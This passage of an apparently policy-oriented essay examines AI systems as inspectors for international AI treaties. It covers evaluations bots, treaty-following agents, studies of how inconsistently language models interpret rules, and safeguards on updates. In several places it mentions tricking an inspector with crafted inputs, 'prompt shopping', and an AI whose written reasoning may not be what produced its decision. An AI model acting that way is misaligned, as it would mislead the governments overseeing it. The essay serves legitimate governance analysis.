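Some of this literature finds the growth of safeguards encouraging. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that the IAEA's first rules covered only research and small power reactors, and suggests that an AI agency's responsibilities could also evolve step by step. In *Case Study*, which draws lessons for AI standards from IAEA safeguards, Von Knebel concludes that the IAEA could improve its system "without strong opposition". That is hard to reconcile with the dispute over the State-level concept, which he calls controversial. He also recommends that AI safeguards be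 non-discriminatory and that inspectors tailor them to each laboratory, but doesn't explain how outsiders would tell fair tailoring from favouritism. His suggestion to define non-compliance by a number, such as a percentage of computing above what a developer declared, is more useful because it leaves the inspector less to interpret.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a good deal of criticism of the "IAEA for AI" idea, partly because AI may develop faster than an institution can respond. That possible speed is one reason to want an AI inspector, and also why such an inspector would need frequent updates.

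### AI systems that would do the checking

Governments may want to test each other's AI models, but a proper test requires deep access, which few would give a rival's experts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that rivals could jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both sides trust. It would run the experiments, including retraining the model if necessary, and output only a result that reveals nothing sensitive. Another AI system might review a developer's code for compliance in the same way.

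They rated the feasibility of such systems as medium and expected them to take one to four years. They also warned that a system capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and that someone might trick it with carefully designed inputs. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready within a year. AI systems have since become much more capable, which makes it easier to hand over the work to them but does little to show that they can be trusted with it.

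A related proposal would build compliance into the AI systems that governments use. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes agents that would carry out a state's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. The idea extends "law-following AI", which *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls a "plausibly desirable" technology. A treaty-following agent would limit its own actions rather than report on others, but like an inspector, it would have to interpret the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies the proposal's technical assumption, that an AI system can correctly judge whether an action is legal before taking it.

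Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are probably too brittle for this, and they want independent human experts to keep the final say on interpretation. They also suggest that if international law attributes an agent's conduct to the state that uses it, that conduct might count as state practice in interpreting the treaty. An interpretation that came from a developer's training data could then become part of the law because enough copies of the agent had followed it.

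### Where an AI inspector would interpret

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above a fixed amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could spread a run over many small data centres. The inspector's written guidance would have to specify whether that counts as one run or many, and the guidance could change without anyone amending the treaty.

The examples that developers use to train the inspector also contain an interpretation of the agreement. If human reviewers label a hundred past cases as violations or not, the system learns the pattern they followed, including distinctions that nobody wrote down. A reporting threshold then sets how suspicious a record must look before the parties hear about it. As with the IAEA's significant quantities, the inspector's staff may set this number.

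A change in data sources can also change what an AI inspector catches, even if the meaning of the rule stays the same. An inspector that had only seen logs from chips might start using electricity bills or reports from a rival's intelligence service, and would then catch different conduct, and perhaps different countries. A software update can change the data sources, guidance, threshold and training together, sometimes in ways the developers did not intend. A diplomat could read the guidance and the threshold, but would learn little from the training examples and nothing useful from the billions of numbers inside the model.

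An AI inspector that reports only violations protects the parties' secrets, but it also hides the cases it dismissed. If it began to interpret the rule too narrowly, the parties would see fewer reports and might conclude that everyone was complying.

### How steady language models' readings are

Researchers have tested how language models interpret rules and legal texts, though mostly not treaties. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation device is a car "accessory", and worded each question in nine ways that asked for the same judgement. Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 accounted for five of these, and on another 63 disputes it gave the same verdict under eight of the nine wordings.

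The result is less damning than it sounds, partly because some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that a customer is not covered. But when the researchers left out the four most troublesome wordings, the models were still unanimous only a third of the time. Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with human volunteers. After calibration against the volunteers' answers, GPT-4 at its best predicted the majority view 83 percent of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. The models were old or fairly small, and they had no room to reason because the test used the first word of the answer.

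Earlier tests used fewer questions. As Purushothama and colleagues recount, Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that various models' answers depended considerably on the wording. Brandon Waldon and co-authors used two scenarios to show how easily someone can manipulate the answer with small edits to the question. The danger is "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want.

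AI models can give different answers to the same legal question even when the wording is identical. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models answered each of 500 legal questions 20 times. They changed their answer at least once on 10.6, 43.0 and 50.4 percent of the questions. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found none of the analysis unsound. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to control an AI inspector by reading its explanations, because the models produced good arguments for either side.

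*JudgeSense* (2026) separates this randomness from the effect of wording. It gave 25 AI judges 880 items, each under two instructions that differed only in wording, and compared how often a judge's two answers agreed with how often they agreed when the same instruction was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the drop was large enough to matter in practice on two of them. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. One judge also became much less consistent with itself when it ran inside an agent's software, which is how an AI inspector would probably run.

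The test closest to an inspector's work used rules for AI behaviour. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules they had adapted from the principles for Anthropic's model Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two very general rules, including one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. All five models tended to read the rules broadly, though not in every case.

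He and colleagues then told the models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly by the text or broadly by the purpose. They used 5,000 conversations to test the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict from five judges, entropy is 0 bits if all agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if two do. Leaving the method open gave the highest or nearly the highest entropy for each rule. Specifying a method usually reduced disagreement, but which methods did so depended on the rule.

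Some evidence also favours using AI inspectors. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. The judges responded to the portrait instead of precedent. An AI inspector that ignored a government's popularity would address one of Russia's oldest complaints. However, the experiment used only one case, and ignoring sympathy is not always desirable in a judge.

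None of these studies measures how an AI inspector's readings change after an update. The closest evidence is the disagreement between models, and the panel He and colleagues used included two generations each of the Qwen and Gemma models. A treaty body could keep the wording of its instructions fixed, so sensitivity to wording would matter mainly when someone edited them. The newest models may well be steadier than those in the older tests, but the parties would need to test this on their own rules.

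### An update that changes no rule

An invented example shows how much an update could matter. An AI inspector checks 10,000 records of computing work, 10 of which are violations. The first version detects 60 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the compliant records as violations. An update raises these figures to 90 percent and 1 percent.

| | First version | After the update |
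|---|---|---|
| Violations reported, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Compliant records reported, out of 9,990 | about 10 | about 100 |
| Total reports | about 16 | about 109 |
| Share of reports that are correct | about 38 percent | about 8 percent |

The new version misses one violation instead of four, which may matter a lot if even one violation is dangerous. It also makes nearly seven times as many accusations, and more than nine in ten of them are wrong. If a human investigator needs one day to check each accusation, the work grows from about 16 days to 109.

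The totals are not enough to determine why the reports increased. The developers may have lowered the reporting threshold, or the new version may apply a broader interpretation of "training run". In the second case, some of the 100 records are false alarms only under the old interpretation, and a government that favors the broader one would call them violations that the first version missed. The table can label them as errors only because the example assumes that someone has already settled what the rule means.

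The burden of false alarms could also fall unevenly. If one country keeps its logs in a format that was rare in the training examples, most of the false alarms might come from there. Its government would see this as discrimination, even though the same software had checked every country.

### Comparison with a human secretariat

AI inspectors have one large advantage over the IAEA's staff, which is that the parties can keep an unchanged copy of a version and run it again years later. They could give the old and new versions the same records and compare the results before the new version inspected anybody. They can't run the same test with an inspector from 1985 to find out whether the Secretariat's reading of paragraph 2 has changed since then.

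An AI inspector's reasons are harder to check than a human official's. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the reasoning an AI system writes down may not be what produced its decision, and that a very capable system could justify a flawed interpretation so well that nobody would notice the flaw. Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, but their colleagues may object, and governments that understand roughly how people think can question them.

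The State-level concept spread over more than a decade, so governments had time to notice and complain, but an AI update could reach every inspection on the same day. Human inspectors also make different mistakes, so a second inspector may catch what the first missed, while copies of one model are likely to miss the same things.

### Limits on updates and what they cost

The parties could insist on approving each new version, but they would also need to know that the approved version was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a model's weights and code, so that others can confirm that the same model is running. They thought this was close to ready but were unsure whether existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

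The main drawback of requiring approval for updates is delay. If all parties must agree, a government that has learned to evade the current system can veto the update that would catch it. Deciding by consensus likewise makes it hard to change an existing interpretation. AI developers might change their methods several times during one negotiation. Majority approval would be faster, but the majority could then impose an interpretation on the rest, which is acceptable for a better detector and much less so for a new duty. The parties might allow urgent technical fixes without a vote, but someone would then have to decide which updates were merely technical, as the Secretariat did, controversially, with the State-level concept.

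Published test cases would shift part of the argument from what the rules mean to how specific examples should be judged. The parties would agree in advance on how the inspector should judge, for example, a training run split between four data centres, and no version could be used until it passed the tests. The set would need many ordinary compliant records as well as hard cases. In the invented example, the new version wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant records, so a test with 100 of them would produce no false alarms about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.37). With 500 records, that chance falls below 1 percent.

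A drawback of open test cases is that developers can train their systems to pass them, and states that intend to cheat can prepare for them too. Von Knebel notes that the IAEA had met all of its inspection goals in Iraq before the secret programme came to light. The parties could keep some cases secret, but a trusted group would have to choose them, and governments would want to know who was in it.

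Of these limits, notice of changed outcomes seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. Before each update, the operators would run both versions on the same past records and tell the parties which kinds of verdict had changed, and for whom. In the example, at least 93 records would change from unreported to reported, so nobody could describe the update as routine. Such notice takes extra computing and staff time, and a detailed notice might expose confidential work or show cheats what the inspector had started to look for. Because the comparison uses only past records, it also would not show how the new version treats a cheating method that nobody has tried yet.

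An accused party should be able to appeal to people who can see the evidence and overrule the machine. But a hundred false alarms could overwhelm such a panel, and a dangerous project could continue for months before it ruled. Appeals also would not catch violations that the inspector failed to report. Random checks of unreported records would be of limited help. The first version in the example misses four violations among 9,984 unreported records, and an auditor who examined 100 of them would have about a 4 percent chance of finding one. Planting known violations among the records would test the inspector better, though the auditors would have to make them realistic and keep them secret from the inspector's operators.

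Finally, the parties could apply an expiry rule to software too, so that a new interpretation lapsed unless they approved it within, say, a year. The operators could still respond quickly to a new kind of evasion. But approval could fail for unrelated reasons, because a wider deadlock can block even a routine text, as happened to the General Conference's safeguards resolution in 2026. So the treaty would have to specify what happens when an interpretation lapses. Returning to the last approved version would let inspections continue, but the parties would have had at least a year to study that version's weaknesses.
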